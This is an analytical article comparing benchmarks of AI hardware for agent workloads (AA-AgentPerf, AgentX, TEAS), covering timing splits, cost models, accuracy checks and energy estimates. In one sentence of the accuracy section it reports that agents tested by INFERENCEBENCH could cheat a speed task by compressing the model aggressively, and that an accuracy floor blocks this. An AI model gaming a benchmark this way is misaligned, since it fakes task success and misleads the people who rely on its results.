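| Longest context | About 131,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Main results | Total throughput against output speed, per megawatt, chip or rental dollar | Throughput and cost against speed per user, together with TTFT |
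| Test data | Private, with a sample for participants | Public |
| Tuning | Vendors, or Artificial Analysis where no vendor has submitted | Mainly public recipes, with work by vendors and software developers |
| Chips at launch | NVIDIA H200, B300 and GB300; AMD MI355X | Nine NVIDIA and AMD products, including those four |

Vendors can't tune for AA-AgentPerf's private sessions, but outsiders can't repeat the full test. AgentX is open under the Apache 2.0 licence, and SemiAnalysis publishes the configuration and logs behind each result. Developers have used AgentX as a target for more than 70 changes to serving software. Quilici and colleagues expect most of these changes to help real users too, which is plausible for those that avoid processing the same prompt repeatedly. Some could still help more on AgentX's 393 public sessions than on other work, which a private test set would help to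 detect.

Tuning affects the results of both benchmarks. Artificial Analysis names whoever supplied each configuration, so readers can see when a vendor's best effort is being compared with an outsider's. SemiAnalysis prefers the standard versions of open software because most customers run them, but it also publishes results for vendors' own programs, such as ATOM. AMD's position can look quite different depending on which results a buyer considers relevant.

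Both benchmarks use delays in place of running the tools. The median gap between turns is 3.84 seconds in AgentX and about one second in AA-AgentPerf. Roughly a tenth of AgentX's gaps exceed a minute, probably because the agent was waiting for a person. Artificial Analysis plans to add a test of how quickly processors run tools, while TEAS already includes the time spent running tools in its session times.

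More chips have since appeared in AgentX results. Amazon submitted its Trainium3 chip on 25 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*). The preview showed up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of GB300. In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, NVIDIA claims that its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 delivers up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt at 160 tokens a second per user, and that its cost per token is up to 35 times lower. NVIDIA made those measurements itself and published them before SemiAnalysis had reviewed them. Neither benchmark's launch results included Tenstorrent or Cerebras, the two newer chip makers that TEAS covers.

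## September 2026: What TEAS runs and times

TEAS runs real tasks, including some in which the model uses tools, and times the whole system that completes them. These details come from EPCC's release announcement, which includes no model names, task names, sample counts or results.

Two earlier tools, *MoE-CAP* and *Agent-CAP*, give some idea of how the team may take its measurements. *Agent-CAP* times each step of an agent's work. The GitHub account Auto-CAP hosts both tools, and both acknowledge an ARIA grant for "Technical Area 4 Benchmarking". ARIA (2025) gave its February request for a benchmarking team the same number, TA 4. ARIA expected to make only one award, so Luo Mai's group at Edinburgh very probably won it, which strengthens the case that TEAS came out of that request. Neither tool's documentation mentions TEAS, so TEASBench may work differently.

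### Real tasks at their natural lengths

*MoE-CAP* has a mode for fixed-length tests, with presets of about 4,000 or 13,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. This mode repeats short prompts until they are long enough, cuts off long ones, and skips the accuracy check, presumably because a cut-off question has no right answer. TEAS keeps prompts at their original length, so the team can still check the answers, which it needs to do to confirm that a run finished cleanly.

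Natural lengths can also reveal failures that occur only in long sessions, such as the MI355X's early trouble with Kimi K3. EPCC doesn't explain what TEAS reports when a configuration can't hold the longest sessions. Leaving those sessions out would make that configuration look better than it should, because it would be tested on easier work than the others.

The drawback is that results vary more. Tasks differ in length, and an agent may take different routes through the same task because models usually generate text partly at random. Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve this, because chips differ in how they round arithmetic. That can change a single token, which can lead the agent to open a different file.

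Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 12 calls of 5 seconds each on one chip and in 20 calls of 4 seconds each on another. The second chip handles each call faster, but its model time is 80 seconds, against 60 for the first. A benchmark that reported only the time per task would wrongly rank the second chip as slower. Reporting the number of calls and the time per call as well would show that the second chip took longer because the agent made more calls.

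Artificial Analysis and SemiAnalysis avoid the problem by replaying recorded sessions. EPCC doesn't specify whether TEAS replays recordings or runs its agents live. The accuracy check suggests that at least some tasks run live, since the model's answers don't affect a replay.

### What versions keep comparable

TEAS versions its workloads, so each result belongs to a particular version of the tasks. The tasks have to change as agents' work changes, and without version labels, nobody could tell whether a better result came from the chip or from easier tasks.

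Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, changes versions quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* uses version 4.0 and lists 2.1 as a legacy test. But *RSIBench-Infra* (November 2026), which tests whether AI agents can speed up the software that trains and runs models, takes its agent workload of 894 requests in 20 sessions from version 2.1. Two hardware results "on Terminal-Bench" could therefore be based on quite different workloads.

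Results from different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable. Suppose chip A averages 100 seconds per task on version 1, and a newer chip B averages 110 seconds on a harder version 2. Those two figures don't show which chip is faster. If the team also runs chip A on version 2 and it averages 150 seconds, then chip B is 1.36 times as fast. The team therefore has to retest at least some older hardware on each new version, which takes money and continued access to the machines.

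Some parts of an agent's task are also hard to keep constant. A web search may return different pages next month, or take longer. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a desktop computer, has a similar problem with models it reaches over the internet. Its results hold only for the time of testing because the companies that provide the models can change their speed and price. The TEAS team can avoid that by running models on its own hardware, but any tool that depends on an outside service would reintroduce the problem.

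### Separating model compute from tool wait

TEAS times the full system because agents' tools run on the ordinary processor, the CPU. It splits the measured time into model compute and tool wait. ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab also tests whole systems, because an improvement in one component may disappear or become more valuable once that component is in a complete rack.

Take an illustrative session with 60 seconds of model compute and 40 seconds of tool wait. A chip that is twice as fast cuts the compute to 30 seconds but leaves the tools as they were. The session falls from 100 seconds to 70, so it finishes 1.43 times as fast. In general, for compute time *C*, tool wait *W* and a chip that is *s* times as fast,

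$$\text{gain} = \frac{C + W}{C/s + W}$$

This is Amdahl's law, a standard result about speeding up one part of a process. Even an infinitely fast chip would leave the 40 seconds of tool wait, so the gain in this example can never exceed 2.5. The balance between compute and tools makes a large difference:

| Model compute | Tool wait | Gain from a chip twice as fast | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
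| 90 s | 10 s | 1.82 | 10 |
| 60 s | 40 s | 1.43 | 2.5 |
| 20 s | 80 s | 1.11 | 1.25 |

Sessions like the last one may be common. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined ten agent applications and found that parts other than the model, such as document search and the sandboxes that run code, frequently accounted for most of the delay and cost. Most of these applications used a model through a commercial service from Alibaba, and the model's share could be larger on a slower system.

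The split also separates a chip's speed from that of the computer around it. Suppose the faster chip comes in a machine with a slower CPU, and the tools now take 60 seconds instead of 40. The session takes 90 seconds, only 10 fewer than before. Without the split, a buyer might conclude that the new chip was barely faster, even though a better CPU would recover most of the lost speedup. *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026) instead tries to measure the CPU's part of agent work without a GPU.

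Compute and tool wait may not account for all of a run's time. A request can also wait in a queue, and the agent program needs time to assemble each prompt. In the sample output in the documentation for Auto-CAP's tool, three steps add up to 881 of the run's 1,235 milliseconds, which leaves 354 milliseconds outside any step. These are demonstration figures, but a real timer can leave similar gaps. If TEAS counts everything that isn't compute as tool wait, these gaps will make the tools look slower than they are.

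Time is also harder to divide when subagents work in parallel. If one is using the model while another waits for a test to finish, the same second counts as both compute and tool wait, and the two would add up to more than the length of the session. The formula above holds only if they never overlap, so it would also give the wrong figure for the gain from a faster chip.

Auto-CAP's tool goes beyond a two-way split, with separate labels for prefill, decode, document retrieval, tool calls and code execution, because different parts of the system limit each one. It can take times from the computer's clock or from CUDA events, which are timestamps that the GPU records as it works. This choice matters because a program can hand work to a GPU and carry on before the GPU has finished, so a carelessly placed clock reading comes too early. Tenstorrent and Cerebras chips don't run CUDA, so a comparison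 that includes them probably has to time each call from sending the request to receiving the answer. "Model compute" would then include some queueing and communication.

TEAS also needs to define when a session starts and ends, which EPCC doesn't specify. *cua-speedrun* excludes preparing the task, starting the agent and checking the result from its measured time. For a short coding task, starting a fresh sandbox could take longer than the work itself, so including it might change which system looks faster.

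### Using the chip while an agent waits

During the 40 seconds that a session waits for its tools, the chip can serve other sessions. This doesn't shorten the first user's wait, but it lowers the cost of each task because more tasks share the same hour of hardware.

Suppose the slower chip costs £2 an hour and the faster one £3.20. For simplicity, assume that each chip handles one model call at a time and that there is enough CPU capacity to run every session's tools at full speed. In the best case, two sessions are enough to keep the slower chip busy, and three are enough for the faster one.

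| | Slower chip | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and tool wait per session | 60 s + 40 s | 30 s + 40 s |
| **One session at a time** | | |
| Time per session | 100 s | 70 s |
| Sessions per hour | 36 | 51 |
| Cost per session | 5.6p | 6.2p |
| **Chip always busy** | | |
| Time per session | 120 s | 90 s |
| Sessions per hour | 60 | 120 |
| Cost per session | 3.3p | 2.7p |

The faster chip costs 12% more per task than the slower one when each runs one session at a time, but 20% less when sessions share the chips and keep both always busy. This reversal happens at any price premium between 43% and 100%, because the faster chip completes 1.43 times as many sessions as the slower one when it has to wait for tools and twice as many when it doesn't. Sharing also makes each user wait longer, since the chip may be busy with another session when a tool finishes. Buyers with the same measurements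 could therefore choose different chips, depending on whether they want the quickest answer or the cheapest task.

Real chips can also process several users' calls together in a batch, so sharing can help much more than in this example. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) measured 58,383 millijoules per output token for a single coding agent on a system with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs. A steady stream of 16 requests a second used 920 millijoules per output token, about 1/63 as much. The single agent used more partly because it spent time waiting for tools, but also because there were no other calls to batch with its own and its growing prompts needed more prefill.

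Many organisations don't have enough work to keep a chip busy. imec points out that demand from programmers falls almost to zero overnight and peaks in the afternoon, while a company that owns its hardware pays for it around the clock. Average GPU utilisation for companies' internal developer tools is 15% to 22%, according to published figures. In the example above, a team with 10 tasks an hour would use the slower chip 17% of the time. It would pay 20p per task on the slower chip and 32p on the faster one, because it wouldn't use the faster chip's extra capacity.

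A buyer therefore can't work out the cost of a task from the split between compute and tool wait alone. They also need to know how many sessions shared the system during the test, and how closely that matches their own demand. EPCC reports that TEAS tracks both throughput and latency, but not how many sessions it runs at once.

### What it takes to repeat a result

The TEAS team says its pipelines are open from start to finish, so that anyone can trace each published number back to the model. In principle, an outsider could run the same tasks on the same kind of hardware and check the result.

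The name of the chip and the model would not be enough to do this. The launch scripts in *RSIBench-Infra* fix five things:

- the container image, which is a packaged copy of the software
- the checkpoint, or exact set of model weights
- the precision of the numbers
- the settings that divide the work among chips
- the hardware itself

Small settings can affect the results of *MoE-CAP*, a tool that tests mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Its example command for the serving program vLLM allows up to 131,072 tokens in a batch. Its developers set the limit this high partly because vLLM mixes prefill and decode, which makes them hard to measure separately. Someone who left the limit at its default could get a different speed from the same model and chips. The tool also records which parts of the model each token uses, and a tester who wants only speeds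 has to turn this off on both the server and the program that sends the requests.

An agent benchmark adds the tools to this list, so an outsider would need the same agent program, task files and time limits, and a similar CPU. To reproduce the cost figures, they would also need the prices the team used and the date it collected them.

The hardware may be harder to access than the code. Few laboratories have a Cerebras machine, for instance. If the team publishes its raw logs, people without the chip can still check the calculations, and they may spot a failed session or a number the team left out. But they can't tell from the logs whether the machine was unusually slow, or whether better settings would have made it faster.

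### Sample counts and the first results

The TEAS roadmap includes more samples for each configuration, which suggests that the team considers the first counts too low for at least some purposes. The number of samples is especially important when sessions run to their natural lengths, because a few long ones can dominate an average.

Suppose sessions average 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 50. With 25 sessions, the uncertainty in the average is about 20 seconds either way (two standard errors). To detect a 5% difference between two chips with the same confidence, the team would need about 800 sessions on each, if it drew the tasks separately for each chip. Running 800 sessions one after another would take 22 hours, or about 56 days for 60 configurations.

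Running the same tasks on both chips requires far fewer tasks, because the team can compare the two times for each task and long tasks no longer distort the result. If the gap between the two times had a standard deviation of 10 seconds across tasks, 16 tasks would be enough to detect the same 5% difference. If live agents often took different routes on the two chips, the standard deviation might be 40 seconds, and the team would need 256 tasks. A fixed version of the workload makes this comparison possible, and replaying recorded sessions would make it more precise.

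EPCC doesn't define a sample. In *MoE-CAP*'s settings, the number of samples is the number of items the benchmark runs, and the example for fixed-length tests uses 100. If TEAS uses the word the same way, the plan is to run more tasks, which would make the results more representative of real work. The team could also repeat the same tasks more often. That would show how much results for the same task vary on the same system, but little about how a chip handles other tasks.

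Until the counts are public, the large differences in the first TEAS results are safer to rely on than the small ones. A threefold difference in cost would probably remain after more testing, but a 5% lead might not. More samples can't correct an error that affects every run, such as a poor software setting or a misplaced timer.

Independent reproduction could find such errors. The team also lists it as future work, so there had probably been few or no outside checks when TEAS came out. The most useful checks would come from teams that set up the system themselves on different machines, since rerunning the pipeline on the original machine would repeat any fault in its setup.

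## How TEAS counts cost, accuracy and performance

TEAS reports cost, accuracy and performance together for each configuration, under the name CAP. *MoE-CAP* used the same name for a benchmarking method in December 2024 and was revised in 2025. Eleven of its 16 authors, including Luo Mai, worked at the University of Edinburgh. The others came from Microsoft Research, Peking University and NetMind.AI. Edoardo Ponti, one of the Edinburgh authors, also listed an affiliation with NVIDIA, whose chips TEAS tests. The ARIA benchmarking grant supported Mai, Ponti and the lead author, Yinsicheng Jiang.

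Adrian Jackson, who wrote EPCC's announcement, did not co-write *MoE-CAP*, and the announcement doesn't mention it. The paper is therefore good evidence of how part of the team has thought about cost, but it doesn't document TEAS.

### A cost formula for mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups called experts. For each token, a small component called the router picks a few experts in each layer, and the chip skips the rest. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. Its router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one more expert processes every token.

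The server must still store all the experts, because the next token may need different ones. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-R1 takes 671 gigabytes, while a decode step for a single user fetches about 37. Some operators therefore keep part of the model in the computer's ordinary memory or on a solid-state drive, which cost much less per gigabyte than GPU memory. Engineers call this offloading. The CPU may also do some of the arithmetic.

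*MoE-CAP* objected that existing benchmarks counted only the cost of the GPUs, and added up the whole server instead:

$$C_{\text{hardware}} = C_{\text{GPU}} + C_{\text{CPU}} + C_{\text{motherboard}} + C_{\text{memory}} + C_{\text{SSD}}$$

The formula has no separate term for the links between parts, because a buyer pays for them in the price of the GPUs and the motherboard. Energy comes on top. The method multiplies the average power draw of the processors, memory and links by the server's lifetime *R*, then spreads the total over every token the server produces at throughput *T*:

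$$C_{\text{token}} = \frac{C_{\text{hardware}} + \text{energy used} \times \text{price of energy}}{T \times R}$$

For example, the paper priced a server with eight NVIDIA A100 GPUs, 2 terabytes of ordinary memory and recent AMD processors at about $176,000. A buyer who planned to run everything on the GPUs could save $20,000, or 11% of the price, by choosing weaker processors and less memory. A benchmark that counted only the price of the GPUs would miss this saving.

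In May 2025, the main text of *MoE-CAP* described the cost model only in words, and a later version added the equations there. The equations have no terms for rent, cooling, staff or the network between servers. They also use one throughput figure for the server's whole life. If that figure comes from a benchmark run, the formula gives the cost of a server that runs at full load until its owner retires it.

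### How much of a chip's bandwidth a model uses

Memory bandwidth utilisation compares the data a chip fetches each second with the most it could fetch. The usual formula counts every weight in the model at every decode step, which gives absurd results for mixture-of-experts models. Suppose a model has 40 gigabytes of weights but uses 10 of them in a step, along with a KV cache of 2 gigabytes. Each step takes 10 milliseconds on a chip that can fetch 2,000 gigabytes a second. The usual formula gives a utilisation of 210%. *MoE-CAP* replaced the full model with the weights that a step actually uses:

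$$\text{sparse utilisation} = \frac{(\text{weights used} + \text{KV cache}) / \text{TPOT}}{\text{peak bandwidth}}$$

In the same example this gives 60%. When the researchers profiled one layer of the Mixtral-8x7B model, the usual formula overestimated memory use by more than 260%, while theirs was within 1%.

They made the same correction to the measure of arithmetic use and reported agreement with a profiler to within 0.05 percentage points, but utilisation in the tests never reached 1%. With one user on Mixtral, the formula gave 0.06% and the profiler 0.08%, so the estimate was a quarter too low.

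A buyer can use the corrected figure to work out how much bandwidth to pay for. If a model needs 400 gigabytes a second in theory and the system achieves half its peak bandwidth, the buyer needs a chip with a peak of 800 gigabytes a second.

That requirement grows with the number of users, because different users' tokens go to different experts. With eight users in a batch, DeepSeek-R1 activated 18% of its parameters, compared with about 5.5% for a single token. The chip therefore fetched roughly 3.4 times as many weights for eight users as for one. For a model without experts, the chip fetches the same weights in both cases. Batching therefore reduces the weights fetched per user by less on a mixture-of-experts model, at least until the batch is large enough to use nearly all the experts. The researchers calculated that to produce a token every tenth of a second, DeepSeek-R1 needs 1,040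 gigabytes a second for one user and 18,901 with every expert active.

### Two out of three

The main finding of *MoE-CAP* was that systems usually do well on two of cost, accuracy and performance by giving up some of the third. A buyer can keep speed and accuracy by paying for more or better GPUs. Compressing the model's numbers keeps it fast and cheap but can make its answers worse. Offloading preserves accuracy on cheaper hardware but slows the model down.

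One test compared three serving programs on NVIDIA's A5000 workstation GPUs. All ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems. SGLang kept the model on the GPUs and took 0.058 seconds per token. MoE-Infinity, which offloads experts, took 0.15 seconds but needed hardware that cost nearly 60% less. Both got 91.1% of the answers right. K-Transformers was faster than MoE-Infinity and needed even cheaper hardware, but was less accurate.

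The 60% saving is on the purchase price. MoE-Infinity's hardware cost about 40% as much as SGLang's and ran at about 39% of the speed, so if each system served one user around the clock until it wore out, the hardware cost per token would be nearly the same. Offloading would suit someone who can't afford the larger machine or wouldn't keep it busy. It wouldn't make a large volume of work cheaper, and SGLang would probably cost much less per token there because it can batch many users.

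The researchers observed the trade-off in the systems they examined, and say it "typically" holds. Better software can improve speed without reducing accuracy, as vLLM's August update did for NVIDIA's B200. The trade-off applies to systems that already use their hardware well and can no longer improve on one measure without getting worse on another.

### Renting and buying in one model

EPCC says that TEAS evaluates every configuration with a "unified rent-and-buy cost model", but gives no formula or prices. *MoE-CAP*'s formula covers only buying, so the team must have added a way to include rental costs. The following example uses invented prices to show what such a model has to do.

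For example, a server with eight chips might produce 4,000 output tokens a second, or 14.4 million an hour. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the server costs $16 an hour, or about $1.11 per million output tokens.

Suppose the same server costs $300,000 to buy and lasts four years, or 35,040 hours. The purchase comes to $8.56 an hour. Power adds $1.50 an hour, roughly the cost of running a 10-kilowatt server at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total is $10.06 an hour, or $0.70 per million tokens if the server is always busy. If it is busy half the time, the owner pays the same $10.06 an hour for half as many tokens, so the cost per million tokens rises to $1.40.

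Buying becomes cheaper than renting when the share of hours in use exceeds

$$u = \frac{\text{purchase price} / \text{hours owned} + \text{running cost per hour}}{\text{rent per hour}} = \frac{10.06}{16} \approx 63\%$$

Throughput cancels out of this formula. Doubling the server's speed halves the cost per token for both renters and owners, so the break-even point stays at 63%. A buyer can therefore use the speeds TEAS measures to choose a chip, but whether to rent or buy a given machine depends on prices and on how much work the buyer has for it.

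The result rests on several assumptions. The renter pays only for hours of work, and the server runs at full speed during those hours. An idle server draws as much power as a busy one. The buyer pays no interest, gets nothing for the server after four years, and spends nothing on staff, cooling or networking. Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Change to the example | Buying is cheaper above |
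|---|---|
| None | 63% use |
| Server lasts three years | 81% |
| Server lasts five years | 52% |
| Rent averages $1.50 per chip-hour | 84% |
| Rent averages $3 per chip-hour | 42% |
| Buyer borrows the price at 8% a year | 74% |
| Buyer resells the server for $60,000 | 52% |

The rent is especially hard to predict because it may fall over the next four years, while an owner's purchase price is fixed on the first day. How the renter pays affects the comparison between renting and buying even more. Someone who reserves the machine day and night pays $16 an hour, even when it is idle, and buying is then cheaper at any level of use.

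A break-even point of 63% means about 15 hours of work a day, every day. A team that works eight hours a day, five days a week, could reach only 24%.

At advertised rents, buying can look better than in this example. For imec's *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*, researchers ran 64 coding tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro test on several systems in July 2026 and calculated the cost. The open model GLM-5.2 took 101 minutes on a server with eight NVIDIA B200 chips. Renting the server for that time cost $71.23, while owning it cost $13.84, with the purchase spread over five years. At those prices, buying is cheaper if the server is in use more than about 19% of the time, or 23% after adding the $1.50 an hour for power that imec left out. The rent works out to about $5.30 per chip-hour, far above the $2 in the example. At the 15% to 22% utilisation typical of companies' developer tools, renting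 and buying would cost about the same.

Buyers can also pay a model provider for each token instead of renting or owning chips. DeepSeek charged $2.13 for the same 64 tasks on its V4-Flash model. Running that model on four H200 chips cost $7.19 if they were rented and $1.90 if they were owned and fully used. An owner would have to keep the chips busy more than 89% of the time to beat DeepSeek's price. For GLM-5.2, the provider charged $92, and owning the B200 server was cheaper above 15% use. A comparison of only renting and buying would show the best way to run V4-Flash on one's own hardware, but not that almost nobody would save money by doing so. EPCC doesn't mention providers' prices as part of TEAS, though it lists AI users among the people the benchmark is for.

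### A map instead of a ranking

EPCC calls the output of TEAS a "hardware suitability map". *MoE-CAP* included plans for a similar "System Selection Map" of the best hardware and software for different uses. Its appendix already contained a small version, written as rules. For example, one rule recommended K-Transformers with a compressed model for a workstation GPU with up to eight users and a tight budget.

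Three invented configurations show why a map can be more useful than a ranking:

| | Cost per task | Time per task | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration A | 4 cents | 180 s | 20 Wh |
| Configuration B | 10 cents | 60 s | 35 Wh |
| Configuration C | 12 cents | 90 s | 45 Wh |

B is cheaper and faster than C and uses less energy, so there is no reason to choose C on these measures. B costs 6 cents more per task than A but finishes two minutes sooner, so it is the better choice for anyone who values the time at more than $1.80 an hour. That would include almost any programmer waiting for a result. A company that runs its tasks overnight has little reason to pay for the speed, so A suits it better.

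Ranking the three requires putting a value on time. At $1 an hour, A scores 9 cents and B 11.7, so A ranks first. At $5 an hour, A scores 29 cents and B 18.3, so B does. Anyone who publishes a ranking chooses this value for every reader, usually without stating it. C is worse than B whatever value is chosen. A map may be most useful for ruling out configurations like C, provided the gaps are larger than the measurement error.

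A system also drops out of the comparison if it can't reach the speed a buyer needs. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares prices on DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens a second per user. In its fixed-length test of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, NVIDIA's B300 costs $1.41 per million tokens and the larger GB300 NVL72 costs $2.10. AMD's MI355X can't reach that speed, so it has no price. In the agent test, AgentX, none of the four systems with data can reach it. A ranking would need a rule for placing a system that is cheap at 50 tokens a second but can't reach 200.

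### The case for a single figure

Many buyers will still want one number. Tom's Hardware described dollars per million tokens as the "magic number" that AI projects care about. The Next Platform's *We Need A Proper AI Inference Benchmark Test* makes the fullest argument for simple price and performance figures, citing the history of databases. In 1985 Jim Gray, an engineer at the computer maker Tandem, proposed a standard test based on bank transactions that gave each system's cost per transaction. Vendors manipulated the early tests, so in 1989 Gray helped set up the Transaction Processing Performance Council, an industry body that audited results and made vendors disclose their prices and tuning. Buyers could then compare machines with completely different designs.

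The Next Platform wants a few representative AI tests at many price points, with full system prices for a three-year rental and a five-year purchase. It complains that MLPerf publishes neither prices nor power use, and that SemiAnalysis covers too few systems and doesn't show what a complete system costs. TEAS's cost model partly addresses these complaints. The database tests also show how a popular metric can distort what vendors build. On a later test, a vendor might have needed 30,000 or 40,000 disks to get the most from a two-processor server, which made the test too expensive to run.

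Maps can't be added together, so they can't show the total capacity of many kinds of chips. The research organisation Epoch AI needed such a total to find out how fast the world's capacity for running AI is growing. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, combined arithmetic speed, memory and communication between chips into one index. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li used the index and data on chip sales to find that capacity for agent workloads had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

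Chip designers need a target too. If a change to a circuit speeds up prefill but slows down decode, the designer has to weigh one against the other, and a map with dozens of entries doesn't show how. ARIA gave its hardware teams a single ratio as their goal, a thousandfold cut in cost, and demanded full cost models so that the ratio could be trusted.

A benchmark can meet both needs by publishing the map along with a single figure for each of a few named cases, such as the cost per task for an owner at 20% use who needs an answer within two minutes. Readers with other needs could use the map. Nobody can recover the separate costs and speeds from a score that combines them, so TEAS's choice to start with the map seems right to me. Without some standard cases, though, I expect other people to make their own rankings from its data, with weights the team might not like.

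### What the accuracy check can hide

The TEAS team says the benchmark "shows the cost, performance, and accuracy trade-off", but EPCC's announcement says accuracy serves "solely to verify that a run finished cleanly". These statements are hard to reconcile, because a pass-or-fail check can't show how much accuracy a buyer gives up for a lower price.

A pass-or-fail check makes sense when the model and its number format stay the same, because the same weights should give answers of about the same quality on every chip, apart from small rounding differences. A large drop would suggest a fault, like SGLang's cache error. A ranking of chips based on the small differences that remain would mostly reflect chance.

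The difficulty comes when the number format changes. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, so the chip has less data to fetch for each token in a shorter format. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) calculates a minimum of about 21 milliseconds per token for the 8-bit version on an H100. By the same calculation, the 4-bit version could take half as long. It would also leave room for more users' KV caches, which would further reduce the cost per token.

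Rounding each weight to fewer bits can change the model's answers. Newer chips gain more from the shortest formats because they can calculate in them directly. Ali and colleagues list 4-bit arithmetic in the specifications for NVIDIA's B200 and B300 but not for the H100. If a benchmark runs each chip in its fastest format, part of the newer chip's lead may come from using a slightly worse model. A reader who sees only that both runs passed can't tell how much.

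The strictness of the check matters a lot, but EPCC gives no threshold. *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can speed up a model on one H100, requires a faster server to keep at least 95% of the original's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. Without this rule, agents could easily cheat by compressing the model aggressively. Of 180 runs, 34 failed this check or didn't complete it. A model that originally got 80% of the questions right could still pass with 76%. A much tighter limit would need more questions, because a score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

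Small losses in accuracy on single questions can become large over a long agent session. Suppose that each step goes wrong independently with probability *p*, that one bad step makes the task fail, and that the agent finds out only when it runs the final tests. A task of *K* steps then succeeds with probability $(1-p)^K$, and the expected work per success is $1/(1-p)^K$ times the work of one attempt. Ali and colleagues use this formula to calculate that a 1% failure rate per step adds 65% to the work of a 50-step task.

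Now suppose a 4-bit format cuts the cost of each attempt by 25% but raises the failure rate per step from 0.5% to 1%:

| | Success at 16 bits | Success at 4 bits | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 78% | 61% | 4% lower |
| 100 steps | 61% | 37% | 24% higher |

The 4-bit version would look 25% cheaper in a benchmark that measured cost per attempt. With the cost of failed attempts included, it would save almost nothing on the 50-step tasks and would cost more on the longer ones. These failure rates are invented, and real agents often notice and repair their mistakes, which would reduce the effect.

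Ali and colleagues overstate the effect of failures when they claim that a 2% failure rate cancels the benefit of doubling decode speed on a 20-step task. By their own formula, the work rises only 1.5 times, so the faster chip still finishes sooner unless tool calls and other delays take more than half as long as decode does on the slower chip. They made no measurements of their own, so their prediction that rankings by token throughput will differ from rankings by cost per successful task is untested, though plausible for long tasks.

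Counting cost per completed task would bring accuracy back into the comparison. *TAP* (2026), a method for shrinking agent models by removing some of their weights, divides the total GPU time of a test by the number of tasks the model completes, so time spent on failed attempts counts too. In TEAS, though, a weak model would make every chip look expensive. In imec's tests GLM-5.2 solved 63% of the tasks and the small model Qwen3.6 only 37%, a difference that has nothing to do with the hardware. Cost per completed task is a fair way to compare two number formats of the same model. TEAS could publish each run's score and number format next to its cost, so that readers could calculate this themselves without TEAS having to rank accuracy.

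### Energy tracked before it is measured

EPCC lists energy efficiency among the things TEAS tracks for every configuration, but "measured energy metrics" are still on the roadmap. The first release most likely estimates energy, perhaps by multiplying a chip's rated power by the time a task takes, but EPCC doesn't describe the method.

Estimates from rated power can go wrong for agents in particular, since a chip draws less power while it waits for tools. Consider two invented chips that each run one session at a time, with 60 seconds of model compute and 40 seconds of tool wait:

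| | Rated power | Draw when busy | Draw when waiting | Energy from rated power | Actual energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip X | 700 W | 600 W | 150 W | 70 kJ | 42 kJ |
| Chip Y | 600 W | 550 W | 350 W | 60 kJ | 47 kJ |

X uses less energy than Y because it draws so little power while it waits, even though the estimate makes Y look more efficient. Serving other sessions during the waits would reduce the difference.

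An energy estimate based on the accelerator alone also leaves out the processor that runs the tools. *MoE-CAP* gives the example of an AMD processor with a peak draw of 280 watts beside a GPU with a peak of 300. TEAS already times the whole system, so its energy figures should cover it too.

A buyer who wants to save energy should compare systems by joules per task rather than by watts. *MoE-CAP* measured the power that systems drew on NVIDIA's H20 chips while running Qwen3-235B-A22B, a model with 235 billion parameters. MoE-Infinity drew the least power, and SGLang with 8-bit numbers drew 2.7 times as much. But SGLang also produced tokens more than 75 times as fast, so it used less than 4% as much energy per token.

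For most buyers, a poor energy estimate would barely change the total cost. In the rent-and-buy example, power makes up $1.50 of the owner's $10.06 an hour. If the true figure were 40% lower, as it is for chip X, the cost per token would fall by only 6%. The same error would matter much more to an operator whose site has a fixed electricity supply. That operator would also need to know the peak draw, because the supply must be enough to run every chip at once.

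## Tenstorrent and Cerebras beside NVIDIA and AMD

Besides NVIDIA and AMD, TEAS covers two newer chip makers, Tenstorrent and Cerebras. Other researchers have tested their hardware, but mostly with short prompts or very few users. The designs differ mainly in where they keep a model's weights and KV caches, which largely determines how well they suit long agent sessions.

### Memory and what agents need from it

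Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, describe an agent's demand on memory with a quantity they call the capacity footprint. (Aaron Zhao also co-leads ARIA's simulation project.) In simplified form, with *B* sessions sharing one copy of the model,

$$\text{memory per session} = \frac{\text{weights}}{B} + \text{KV cache}$$

Llama 3 70B has 140 gigabytes of weights at 16 bits, and a session of 100,000 tokens adds about 33 gigabytes of cache. Ten such sessions sharing one copy of the weights need about 468 gigabytes, or 47 gigabytes per session.

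| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Time to read all of its memory once | Fewest chips for the ten sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 24 ms | 6 |
| NVIDIA B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 24 ms | 3 |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 5.3 TB/s | 36 ms | 3 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 0.002 ms | 11 |
| Tenstorrent Blackhole | 32 GB | 0.51 TB/s | 63 ms | 15 |

The first two columns come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) and, for Blackhole, from *Libtt* (Moritz and Dong, 2026). The other two are calculated from these. For a model without experts, the reading time also limits decode speed, so an H100 with full memory can generate at most about 42 tokens a second for each user, and a Blackhole with full memory about 16.

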